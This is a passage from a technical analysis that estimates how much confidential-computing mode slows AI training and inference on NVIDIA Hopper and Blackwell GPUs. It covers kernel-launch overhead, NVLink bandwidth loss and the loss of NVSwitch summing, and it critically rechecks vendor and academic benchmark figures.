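Queued GPU work can't hide transfer time when the CPU has to stop and wait for the GPU, because the queue then empties. This happens, for example, when a program reads the loss back after every step. Verma and Drean found that a copy from GPU to CPU that normally runs in the background can block the program in confidential mode. Copies to the GPU are also harder to hide in this mode. Yang and colleagues split the work into as many as 64 parallel streams to overlap large transfers with computation, and gained less in confidential mode than in normal mode. Longer kernels made overlap easier.

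### CUDA graphs

A program can also avoid launching kernels individually by recording a fixed sequence of them once as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then replays with one command. In eager mode, the CPU launches every kernel separately at every step.

Asad and Grunseid tested the difference with a small program that imitates a language model generating text. Each step ran 36 layers of five matrix multiplications and a final layer, then copied the result to the CPU, for about 181 launches.

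| | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2,644 µs per step | 6,358 µs per step | 2.41 |
| CUDA graph | 2,500 µs per step | 2,589 µs per step | 1.04 |

The graph removed nearly all of the overhead, which is strong evidence that the launches caused it. It improved speed only slightly in normal mode, so a developer who tested only in that mode might not use it.

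The paper suggests estimating the extra time by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds. For the 181 launches in the eager run, that gives 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured extra time was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per launch. The rule did better on a real inference engine, where it accounted for the extra 2.28 milliseconds per step. Still, an estimate based on 12 microseconds can be too low even when it assumes that nothing overlaps.

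A graph has to repeat the same sequence of launches each time, so a program that changes its batch shape, or reads a value from the GPU to decide what to do next, has to leave the graph or record another. Recording a graph also takes time. The inference engine in that test split its graph at every attention layer and still made about 185 launches per step. Yang and colleagues tried a related technique, merging many kernels into fewer, larger ones, and found that merging everything into a single launch was not the best choice, because the first launch of a new kernel is so slow.

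These tests imitate or run inference. A training step also has a backward pass and an optimiser update, and its kernels tend to run longer because the batches are larger. Graphs would probably save a similar number of microseconds per launch in training, but a smaller share of the step time.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a training step launches 5,000 kernels, each launch takes 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and none of this extra time overlaps with other work. The launches add 5,000 × 12 microseconds = 60 milliseconds. This is 30% more time (a slowdown factor of 1.30) if the step takes 200 milliseconds in normal mode, and 3% more if it takes 2 seconds.

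Using the higher measured launch times changes the estimate considerably for the short step. The last row below uses the 31 microseconds per launch on eight B200s, minus the normal launch time from the single-GPU test.

| Extra time per launch | Added by 5,000 launches | Slowdown of a 200 ms step | Slowdown of a 2 s step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 µs (one B200) | 60 ms | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 19 µs (B300) | 93 ms | 1.47 | 1.05 |
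| 28 µs (eight B200s) | 140 ms | 1.70 | 1.07 |

Overlap can reduce all of these, in the best case to zero. In the 200-millisecond step, kernels run for 40 microseconds on average, which is longer than any launch time in the table. If every kernel ran that long, the launches would add no time, because the CPU could launch each kernel while the GPU was still running the previous one. Real steps mix a few long matrix multiplications with many short operations, so the actual slowdown falls between zero and the estimates without overlap.

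Launches are easy to count with a profiler in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler turns off kernel tracing in confidential mode to stop protected data from leaking through it. The count barely depends on the mode, so the normal-mode figure can be used for confidential mode too.

### Batch size on one GPU

A larger batch makes each kernel run longer but hardly changes the number of kernels, so the relative slowdown from confidential training should shrink as the batch grows. Yang and colleagues tested this by training six image-recognition models, including VGG16 and ResNet50, on the H100 for 200 passes through CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images.

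| Images per batch | Average throughput loss | Average extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 24% | 31% |
| 1,024 | 7.3% | 6.7% |

The worst-affected model at batch size 64 lost 36% of its throughput. The two averages for the larger batch don't quite agree, since a 7.3% loss of throughput implies at least 7.9% more time. Differences of about a percentage point are therefore probably noise.

The improvement is large, but smaller than it would be if the overhead per step were fixed. In that case, making the step 16 times longer would have cut the overhead from 31% to about 2%. So part of the overhead must have grown with the batch, or the step must have lengthened by less than 16 times. Both are likely, because the system has to encrypt every image whatever the batch size, and a GPU processes large batches more efficiently than small ones.

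CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a batch of 64 is very little work for an H100. The 24% figure is best read as a result for an underused GPU. Fine-tuning a language model on a single GPU normally involves far less input data per second and kernels that run much longer.

Number format also affected the results. Mixed precision, which does some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers to save time, slowed confidential training at batch size 64 but sped it up at 1,024. Yang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra operations that convert between formats. A fair comparison of confidential and ordinary training therefore has to use the same number format for both.

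Overhead also falls as batch size grows in inference. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200. The overhead fell from 62.8% with one request at a time to 35.0% with 64.

### Fastrack's figures for an H100

Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024) report much larger slowdowns in *Fastrack*, a paper on ways to speed up confidential GPUs. Its abstract states that training on an H100 is 10% to 455% slower with the GPU enclave. They trained three models on one GPU: ResNet50 on ordinary photographs, the graph network GraphSAGE, and a "two-tower" recommendation model.

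The abstract's range of 10% to 455% mixes two measures. The 10%, for ResNet50, is extra time. The 455%, for GraphSAGE, is roughly the total time with protection as a percentage of the time without it. GraphSAGE took 8.66 milliseconds per batch without protection and 39.16 with it, which is 4.52 times as long, or 352% more.

The timings also come from an emulation. NVIDIA has not published the details of its implementation, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version from the documentation, encrypting on the CPU with OpenSSL and decrypting on the GPU with ordinary kernels. On real hardware, the GPU's copy engines have dedicated circuits for decryption. Their table labels the results "NVIDIA CC", which makes the emulation easy to miss.

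They timed each stage, so the last column below can subtract all the time spent on decryption and tag-checking on the GPU, which the emulation probably exaggerates. This assumes that the work takes no time on NVIDIA's hardware, so the column is a rough lower estimate.

| Model | Normal step | Emulated confidential step | Slowdown factor | Slowdown without GPU-side decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
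| ResNet50 | 35.84 ms | 39.49 ms | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Two-tower | 35.55 ms | 84.96 ms | 2.39 | 1.66 |
| GraphSAGE | 8.66 ms | 39.16 ms | 4.52 | 2.49 |

Even after this correction, the two models that move a lot of data but do little computation slow down badly. GraphSAGE has only three layers, and its GPU spends most of each step waiting for data.

Wang and colleagues also ran the real confidential mode on their H100 but show those times only in a chart. They report that their improved design was faster than NVIDIA's on all three models, and that GraphSAGE still trained 24.2% slower with it than in normal mode. NVIDIA's confidential mode must therefore have slowed GraphSAGE by a factor of more than 1.24 on that machine, which is consistent with the corrected estimate but doesn't confirm it.

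Their design makes three changes. The owner of the data encrypts it with a key that the GPU also holds, so the CPU no longer has to decrypt and re-encrypt it. Each item carries 16 authentication tags instead of one, so the GPU can check 16 pieces at once. The GPU also does most of the cryptographic work while the next batch is arriving. It begins computing before it has checked the tags, and discards the result if the check fails. With all three changes, ResNet50 trained as fast as in normal mode and the two-tower model trained 2.7% slower. Customers could benefit only if NVIDIA adopted changes like these in its driver and firmware. Wang and colleagues had only one H100 and didn't test large language model training.

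### An earlier prototype from Graphcore

Fixed setup also accounted for most of the overhead in an earlier enclave for a different AI chip. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes experimental protections added to a processor made by the British company Graphcore. Encryption engines built into the chip could keep up with the full speed of its PCIe link, 32 GB/s in both directions combined. The owner of the data encrypted the data in advance, so the design did not need a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

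In one experiment, three sizes of the ResNet image model were trained on CIFAR-10, using one chip on a development board at reduced clock speed. The largest took 1,123 seconds to train in confidential mode and 1,089 in normal mode, an overhead of 3%. The smallest had an overhead of 58%.

The encrypted traffic caused only 1.3% of the overhead. Nearly all the rest was time spent programming the encryption engines, which Vaswani and colleagues attributed to unfinished firmware that they expected to improve easily. The prototype never became a benchmark for multi-chip training because it ran on a single chip and left the links between chips unencrypted.

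## Estimating the cost of traffic between GPUs

Training on several GPUs adds a second kind of traffic, the data that GPUs exchange with one another over NVLink. Confidential mode can slow these exchanges in three ways. It adds a roughly fixed delay to each exchange, and it reduces the number of bytes the links carry per second. On Blackwell, the GPUs also can't use the NVSwitch chips to add up gradients and distribute the total, as they can in normal mode. Small messages are slowed mostly by the fixed delay, and large ones by the lower speed.

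### The fixed delay

Verma and Drean found that exchanges of up to 1 megabyte took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which leaves NVLink unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured a small write from one B200 to another, which took a median of 3.7 microseconds in normal mode and 14.5 in confidential mode, a difference of 10.8. The two teams used different Blackwell GPUs, so their agreement is good evidence that the delay is real and about that size.

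A delay of 10 to 15 microseconds is large compared with a fast exchange in normal mode. In the forum thread *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*, a user who had tuned a server with eight B200s got an 8-byte all-reduce down to about 3 microseconds. The delay would make it take four to six times as long. Few training exchanges are that small, and the delay would be negligible on an exchange that takes 100 milliseconds.

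Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that NVIDIA's secure firmware does when it dispatches each operation between GPUs, but they could not confirm this because the firmware is closed. The delay is close to the 12 microseconds that confidential computing adds to a kernel launch on a single B200. The two delays may overlap, because NCCL carries out an exchange with kernels that the CPU launches. An estimate that adds 12 microseconds for every launch and a similar delay for every exchange may therefore count some of the time twice. The two delays are probably not identical, because launches slow down much less on Hopper than on Blackwell, while the exchange delay is nearly the same on both.

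The total delay also depends on whether the delay occurs once per collective operation or once per message. An all-reduce on a ring of eight GPUs takes 14 turns, so a delay of 12.5 microseconds per turn would add 175 microseconds. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, traced the library's code and found that the kernels run through all the turns themselves, and that GPUs on the same server pass data to each other without the CPU. If the delay comes from dispatching the operation, as Verma and Drean think, it should occur once per all-reduce, and the estimates below assume that it does. Lee and colleagues added cryptographic work to every message, which is one reason their slowdowns are so much larger.

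### Lower bandwidth

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink speeds on four B200s, with these results:

| Test | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12.0% |
| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 10.9% |
| Reads by GPU cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18.1% |
| Writes by GPU cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18.3% |
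| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% |
| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% |

The drops in the last column are calculated from the two speeds in each row. They match the published percentages in the first four rows, but Asad and Grunseid give "-10%" for both NCCL rows and "about 10%" in their text. If their speeds are correct, the all-reduce lost 16% of its bandwidth, so moving the same data took 19% longer. Relying on the published 10% would underestimate the extra time by more than 40%.

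The 16% is also more plausible given how NCCL works. Hu and colleagues describe NCCL as moving data with the GPU's ordinary cores, which lost 18%. Copy engines, which are dedicated circuits for moving data, lost 11% to 12%.

Verma and Drean report that large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper. Since Hopper lost 6% without encrypting NVLink traffic, encryption may account for only about half of Blackwell's 11% loss.

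The NCCL speeds in the table are surprisingly low. The first four rows are probably totals over the 12 possible sender and receiver pairs among four GPUs, which makes about 764 GB/s per pair, but the all-reduce reached only 185 GB/s in normal mode. NVIDIA's test program for NCCL reports a "bus bandwidth" that can be compared directly with the speed of the links. According to the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, the program multiplies the plain speed of an all-reduce by 2(N − 1)/N for N GPUs, which is the ratio of the data each GPU sends on a ring to the size of the tensor. If 185 GB/s is the bus bandwidth, the all-reduce used about a quarter of what the links could carry. The test may have used messages too small to fill the links, or averaged over many sizes, in which case some of the 16% drop would come from the fixed delay.

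*The Serialized Bridge* reports copies at 510 GB/s on two B300s inside a confidential virtual machine, but gives no normal-mode speed for comparison. It also reports that when NVLink was disabled, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network connection that ran at about 10 MB/s, some 50,000 times slower. A benchmark that shows an enormous slowdown on several GPUs may therefore have run without working NVLink.

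### Losing the switch

In normal mode, an NVSwitch can do the arithmetic of an all-reduce itself, a feature NVIDIA calls NVLink SHARP. Each GPU sends its tensor to the switch chips, which add the tensors and return the total to all the GPUs. In its post *Upgrading Multi-GPU Interconnectivity with the Third-Generation NVIDIA NVSwitch*, NVIDIA counts 2N + 2 read and write operations for N GPUs, compared with 4N when the GPUs do the adding. For eight GPUs, that is 18 operations instead of 32.

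Another method uses the switch only to copy data. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes a two-step all-reduce for language-model inference. In the first step, every GPU sends each slice of its tensor to the GPU assigned to add up that slice. In the second, each GPU multicasts its finished slice to all the others. A ring all-reduce across eight GPUs takes 14 steps. NVIDIA reports a speedup of up to about three times, mostly with small messages and many GPUs.

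Blackwell's confidential mode rules out both methods. According to Verma and Drean, NCCL then uses a ring, as in the three-GPU example earlier, or a tree. Within one server, NCCL's tree is a chain: partial sums travel along it in one direction and totals return in the other. *Snoopie* (2026), a paper on a tool that records traffic between GPUs, confirmed this pattern on eight GPUs, with the two at the ends of the chain handling less data than the rest. The GPUs in the middle each send twice the size of the tensor, slightly more than the 1.75 times that each GPU sends on a ring of eight.

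When the switch does the summing, each GPU at best sends its tensor only once. A ring of eight GPUs requires 1.75 times as much data, at 89% of the speed, so an all-reduce could take up to 1.75 ÷ 0.89 = 1.97 times as long as in normal mode. According to spicemonkey, a site of technical notes on collective operations, summing in the switch likewise doubles the effective bandwidth of an all-reduce, but for reduce and reduce-scatter it cuts only the number of steps.

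The measured loss is much smaller. On four GPUs the same reasoning predicts a factor of up to 1.69, but Asad and Grunseid's speeds give 1.19. Their all-reduce also lost only three percentage points more than their all-to-all, which cannot use the switch's arithmetic. They don't say whether their normal-mode test used that arithmetic, but it probably did, because NVIDIA's guide to NCCL says the library uses it by default wherever the hardware supports it. Perhaps the messages were too small for the switch to help much. The published microbenchmarks therefore don't show how much the loss matters for large all-reduces on eight Blackwell GPUs. A user can measure the loss on an ordinary server by running the same job with the feature on and then off, using a setting described in the guide.

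Losing the switch has two other effects that a bandwidth test does not measure. When GPUs add the numbers themselves, they use cores that could otherwise be training the model, even if the exchange overlaps with computation. Some software also does not run its fastest routines when multicast is missing. Verma and Drean give the example of an inference routine, merging an all-reduce with the next operation, that NVIDIA had to rewrite to use ordinary shared GPU memory. Custom training kernels could have the same problem.

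### A formula for the added time

The usual model of a message, which spicemonkey sets out in its notes, is a fixed delay plus the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. Subtracting the normal-mode time from the confidential-mode time gives the time added to each training step:

added time = n · d + V · (1/B_c − 1/B_n) − h

Here n is the number of exchanges per step and d is the extra fixed delay per exchange. V is the number of bytes each GPU sends per step, and B_n and B_c are the bandwidths in normal and confidential mode. h is the part of the extra time that overlaps with computation, and it can reduce the added time to zero but not below. If the switch sums data in normal mode but not in confidential mode, the number of bytes also differs, and the middle term becomes V_c/B_c − V_n/B_n, where V_c and V_n are the bytes sent in each mode.

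Suppose the fixed delay d is 12.5 microseconds, the normal bandwidth is 764 GB/s and confidential mode keeps 84% of it. The delay and the lower bandwidth then add equal time when a GPU sends about 50 megabytes per exchange. At 1 megabyte, the delay adds about 50 times as much time as the lower bandwidth, so merging small exchanges would save nearly all of the added time. At 1 gigabyte, merging exchanges would save almost none of it.

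The overlap term is the hardest to estimate, because extra time matters only when an exchange outlasts the computation running alongside it. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* tested inference in normal mode and found that computation mostly hid the time for collective operations over NVLink. Over Ethernet, which had an eighteenth of the bandwidth per GPU, the exchanges outlasted the computation and their full time was visible. Encrypting NVLink traffic is a far smaller change than switching to Ethernet, so exchanges that finish well before the computation should remain hidden.

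### An upper limit from bandwidth alone

A simpler calculation needs only two numbers. Let f be the time that collective operations take in normal mode, as a share of the step, and let b be the fraction of bandwidth that confidential mode keeps. If nothing overlaps, the rest of the step takes the same time as before and the collectives take 1/b times as long. The slowdown is

s = (1 − f) + f/b = 1 + f(1/b − 1)

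If some of the collective time overlaps with computation and f includes all of it, the formula gives an upper limit, because a step cannot grow by more than its exchanges do. If f includes only the time GPUs spend waiting, the formula can be too low, because exchanges that used to finish during computation may slow enough to outlast it.

The table uses 0.84, from Asad and Grunseid's all-reduce, and 0.51, which combines the 89% bandwidth with the largest possible loss from not using the switch on eight GPUs.

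| Share of the step in collectives | Slowdown at b = 0.84 | Slowdown at b = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.038 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.095 | 1.48 |
| 1.0 | 1.190 | 1.96 |

At b = 0.84, a training step that spends a fifth of its time on collectives becomes 3.8% longer, and one that spends half its time on them becomes 9.5% longer. Lower bandwidth alone can lengthen a step by at most 19%. Some training runs measured on real hardware slowed by more than that, so they must have had other overhead, such as kernel launches, the fixed delay or the loss of the switch.

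A communication share of one half is high but realistic. A slide from SPCL (2025), a research group at ETH Zürich, cites a 2024 study by Alnaasan and colleagues in which communication took half of each step during full fine-tuning of a billion-parameter model. SPCL also blames poor use of the network, so the share may be lower on a single NVLink server.

### Model size and tokens per step

Larger models need more computation, which should make the overhead relatively smaller, but they also have more gradients to exchange, and in data parallelism the two effects cancel.

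We can estimate computation time from the number of weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so the total is about six operations per weight per token. With P weights, k tokens per GPU per step and a GPU that performs F operations per second, the computation takes about 6Pk/F seconds.

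The gradient has P numbers of two bytes each. On a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the gradient, so at a bandwidth of B the exchange takes 3.5P/B seconds. The ratio of exchange time to computation time is

r = (3.5 P/B) ÷ (6 P k/F) = 0.58 · F/(B · k)

The number of weights cancels, so r depends only on the speed of the hardware and on k, the number of tokens each GPU processes between exchanges. Asad and Grunseid's B200s each reached about 600 trillion operations per second when training in normal mode. At that speed and a bandwidth of 764 GB/s, r is about 458/k, so the exchange takes as long as the computation when each GPU processes only about 458 tokens per step.

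| Tokens per GPU per step | Share of the step in the exchange | Slowdown at b = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.47 | 1.090 |
| 2,048 | 0.18 | 1.035 |
| 32,768 | 0.014 | 1.003 |

These figures assume that communication and computation don't overlap, so real data-parallel runs should do better. They also assume that NCCL uses the links' full bandwidth. At the 185 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured, the exchange would take about four times as long, and its share at 2,048 tokens would be nearly half.

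Model size still matters indirectly. The number of kernel launches depends mostly on the number of layers and hardly on their width, so a larger model spreads the launch overhead over more computation. Verma and Drean saw this in inference on one H200, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 8% of its throughput and a 70-billion-parameter one lost 1%. But a larger model also leaves less GPU memory for examples. If the user has to cut the batch to make the model fit, each GPU processes fewer tokens per step and the exchange takes a larger share of the step.

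### How the split changes the traffic

The four ways of dividing a training job differ in the number and size of the exchanges they need. The estimates below are for an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (how many numbers represent each token between layers). Eight GPUs process 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens in each step, or 32,768 tokens per GPU. At 600 trillion operations per second, the computation takes 2.6 seconds however the program divides it. The fixed delay is 12.5 microseconds, the normal bandwidth is 764 GB/s, and b is 0.84.

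| Way of dividing the work | Exchanges per step | Data each GPU sends | Added by the fixed delay | Added by lower bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 640 | 28 GB | 8 ms | 7 ms |
| Tensor parallelism | 128 | 481 GB | 1.6 ms | 120 ms |
| Expert parallelism | 128 | 30 GB for each expert a token visits | 1.6 ms | 7.5 ms for each expert |
| Pipeline parallelism | 16 | 4.3 GB | 0.2 ms | 1 ms |

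In data parallelism, the gradient takes up 16 GB and each GPU sends 1.75 times that, or 28 GB. PyTorch usually sends the gradient in 25 MB pieces, which gives the 640 exchanges. At that size, the fixed delay adds slightly more time than the lower bandwidth does, but together they account for only about 0.6% of the step, even if communication doesn't overlap with computation. Fully sharded data parallelism usually gathers the weights once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, then combines the gradients, so each GPU sends 42 GB.

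Tensor parallelism moves far more data. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each on a 2.1 GB tensor with one row for every token in the batch. At 764 GB/s the exchanges take 0.63 seconds in normal mode, a fifth of the step, and the slowdown is about 1.04. At 185 GB/s they would take 2.6 seconds, half of the step, and the slowdown would be 1.095. The uncertainty about NCCL's actual speed therefore matters more here than the fixed delay. Tensor parallelism also depends most on all-reduce, so it could slow down the most when the switch can no longer do the sums.

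A larger batch does not reduce this overhead, because traffic and computation both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Traffic also grows with the model's width and number of layers, while computation grows with the number of weights, which is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. The share of the step spent on exchanges therefore falls only as the model gets wider. A 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192 would spend a little over half as much time on exchanges, relative to computation, as the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. In data parallelism, processing more tokens per step reduces the share spent on exchanges, but using a larger model does not.

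Splitting each layer over more GPUs raises the overhead because each GPU has less computation to do and, on a ring, sends slightly more data. The ratio of communication to computation therefore grows in proportion to N − 1, where N is the number of GPUs, so it is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as high with eight GPUs as with four. Asad and Grunseid got a similar result when they served a large mixture-of-experts model, losing about 3% of throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Verma and Drean served the Kimi K2.6 model with an engine that NVIDIA had not adapted to confidential mode. They also lost more throughput on eight GPUs than on four, but their losses were much larger overall. With one request at a time, they kept 59% of normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, they kept 73% and 68%.

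Expert parallelism relies on all-to-all exchanges, which the switch's arithmetic cannot speed up even in normal mode, so losing that arithmetic in confidential mode does not slow them. The amount of data sent grows with the number of experts each token visits. With small batches, the messages to individual experts are so small that the fixed delay makes up most of the transfer time. Hu and colleagues also note that NCCL's building blocks suit rings and trees better than all-to-all exchanges, so expert parallelism may fall further short of full link speed than the table assumes.

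Pipeline parallelism creates the least traffic, because each GPU in the middle of the pipeline passes on only one set of activations and one of gradients. The table's estimate is for a batch split into eight parts to keep all the GPUs busy, so each of these GPUs sends data 16 times. Encryption adds about a millisecond to a step of several seconds.

Inference tests give some support for the difference between tensor parallelism and the alternatives, because reading a prompt resembles the forward pass of training. Asad and Grunseid lengthened the prompt from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens while keeping the output at 256 tokens. For a model with its attention layers split over two GPUs, the throughput loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. For another model, which used data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the rest, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The models and the numbers of GPUs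 also differed, so the parallelism may not explain the whole difference.

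## Checking the vendors' single-digit figures

The lowest published figures come mostly from companies that sell confidential computing, and they are for inference, when a trained model answers requests. NVIDIA claims "nearly identical throughput" on Blackwell, but Verma and Drean found no measurements in its technical brief to support this. Alongside the claim, NVIDIA mentions servers that support TEE-I/O, the TDISP-based alternative to bounce buffers. Verma and Drean ran their tests through bounce buffers, as did Asad and Grunseid, so neither pair tested TEE-I/O.

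NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises "near-unencrypted performance" for racks of 72 next-generation Rubin GPUs.

### NVIDIA's Qwen3.5 benchmark

In July 2026 NVIDIA published its own measurements. It served Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, from a virtual machine on an eight-GPU B300 server, with confidential computing on and then off. It varied the number of concurrent requests from 4 to 256. Prompts were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long, and every answer was 1,024 tokens.

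| Requests at once | Throughput loss, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA's subtitle advertises 98% of normal performance. The loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 tests and averaged 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary.

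The figures are believable. Asad and Grunseid served a different mixture-of-experts model, MiniMax-M2.7, on eight B200s with the same prompt and answer lengths and 32 requests at once. They lost 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another, on either side of NVIDIA's 6.3%. Their company, Confidential.ai, also has a commercial interest in low figures, but it compared the two modes on the same machine and published the unflattering results too. The gap between the two runs shows that such tests are noisy. NVIDIA gives one number per test and no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two within its table mean little.

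NVIDIA got these results by running SGLang, an open-source inference engine, with patches to the engine and to FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that the engine uses. One change deals with a blocked copy from GPU to CPU, explained below. Another records more of the work, including reading prompts, as CUDA graphs. The last replaces the timer that FlashInfer uses to pick the fastest of several kernels. Confidential mode restricts the usual timers to stop them leaking information, and Asad and Grunseid found that these timers could return negative times, so an unpatched engine may pick a slow kernel.

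Without such changes, the losses are many times larger. When Verma and Drean ran vLLM, another open-source engine, without adapting it to confidential mode, the time between generated tokens rose by about 30% under heavy load and by more than 100% under light load. With NVIDIA's adapted engine, TensorRT-LLM, the increase could be as low as 1%. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, serves models from enclaves and is writing its own patches for vLLM, so it gains both from low overhead and from showing that unpatched software is slow.

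### The option missing from the baseline

NVIDIA notes that its baseline ran without SGLang's --enable-symm-mem option. According to SGLang's *Server Arguments* reference page, the option turns on "NCCL symmetric memory for fast collectives" and is off by default. Symmetric memory consists of matching allocations, one on each GPU, that the GPUs can address directly. In PyTorch's version, according to its developers, a GPU can reach the other allocations either individually or through a multicast address.

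Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast, so the option matters to the comparison. With it off, the normal-mode run probably ran without a speedup that the confidential run could not have had. The baseline may still have used some multicast, because SGLang has a separate option for summing in the NVSwitch. That option is also off by default, but NVIDIA doesn't state how it was set. If both were off, multicast probably had little effect on the comparison.

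NVIDIA's comparison is fair for people who run SGLang with its default settings. Someone whose ordinary server uses symmetric memory would see a larger slowdown than the table shows, because switching to confidential mode would also remove the speedup from symmetric memory. The table gives no way to tell how much larger.

### Arithmetic inside the GPU

The vendors are right that the GPU's own arithmetic hardly slows. *The Serialized Bridge*, from the confidential-cloud company Phala, has the cleanest test. On a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 1,574 trillion operations per second in normal mode and 1,570 in confidential mode, a difference of 0.2%. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, recorded as one CUDA graph so that the CPU did no work between them, took 7.03 seconds in normal mode and 7.04 in confidential mode.

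In Phala's test, GPU memory speed fell 8.8%, from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s, although the paper elsewhere treats memory speed as unchanged. Phala ran each of these tests once, so the drop may be noise. If it is real, it would slow training steps that spend much of their time waiting for memory.

On the same B300, Phala lost 13% to 27% of serving throughput when the server generated text as fast as it could, but only 1.1% in a test that sent 1.19 requests per second. At that rate the server was idle much of the time, so slower steps could use up idle time without reducing the number of tokens served. Throughput measured on a lightly loaded server is therefore almost useless for estimating lost capacity.

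### Two studies on Hopper

Many low figures for Hopper come from Phala's earlier study, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Zhu, Yin and colleagues served three models on a single H100 and a single H200. In their revision of 29 October 2024, they reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for the largest model. The researchers worked at Phala, Fudan University and io.net, a company that rents out GPUs, and io.net and the IOG Foundation funded the research.

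| Model, one request at a time | Loss on H100 | Loss on H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.85% | 8.84% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion weights | 4.58% | 6.24% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | −0.13% | 2.29% |

The near-zero result on the H100 is real, but it mainly reflects how slowly the model ran. Zhu and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-weight model to four bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it generated only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 403 milliseconds. The H100's memory can deliver the 35 GB of compressed weights in about 9 milliseconds, so something other than the hardware's speed was limiting the model. The 8-billion-weight model took about 0.55 milliseconds longer per token in confidential mode. The same delay on a 403-millisecond token would be a loss of 0.14%, too small for the test to detect.

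A more recent study, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), found larger losses. The researchers rented one H100 on Google Cloud and sent requests at a fixed rate to two models. They work for Anonym, Mozilla's advertising-technology business, which would use confidential GPUs rather than sell them. They report that throughput "drops by 17.7% and 21.1%", but their formula divides the difference by the confidential-mode figure, so these numbers are extra time in the sense used here.

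| Model | Normal mode | Confidential mode | As published | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 994 tokens/s | 820 tokens/s | 21.1% | 17.5% |

Arithmetic per step is a better guide to overhead than the total number of weights. In this study the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, slowed down more than Mistral-7B, although Phala found that overhead shrinks with model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights per token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B.

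Wang, Waqas and Smith also ran tests with a set number of concurrent requests, raising that number until throughput stopped growing. For the Qwen model, this happened at about 32 requests in confidential mode and 40 in normal mode. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. They did not profile the cause of the loss, so their work can't show why it was about twice Phala's. Newer inference engines overlap more of the CPU's work with the GPU's, and confidential mode can undo that overlap.

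### The readback that blocks the scheduler

A language model generates text in a loop. At each step the GPU produces one new token for every request in progress and copies those tokens back to the CPU. There the engine's scheduler checks which requests have finished, admits new ones and prepares the next step.

In normal mode, the scheduler starts this copy and can prepare step 11 while the GPU is still computing step 10, so step 11 is ready when the GPU becomes free. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the call that starts it doesn't return until the data has arrived. Although the copy is tiny, the scheduler can't prepare step 11 until step 10 has finished, and the GPU sits idle during that preparation.

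Asad and Grunseid measured the result on one B200 with an unpatched release of SGLang. For comparison, they ran a Mamba hybrid, a type of model for which SGLang had to switch this overlap off in both modes.

| Requests at once | Loss with overlap, Qwen3-8B | Loss without overlap, Nemotron-3-Super-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 34.6% | 2.4% |
| 64 | 38.9% | 1.7% |

The second model is much bigger, which by itself would shrink the percentages. But with 64 requests, confidential mode added only 0.36 milliseconds to its steps, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for the small model. Size can't explain why the bigger model had the smaller absolute delay. GPU measurements also suggest another cause. While serving Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 74% of the time in normal mode and 57% in confidential mode, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts.

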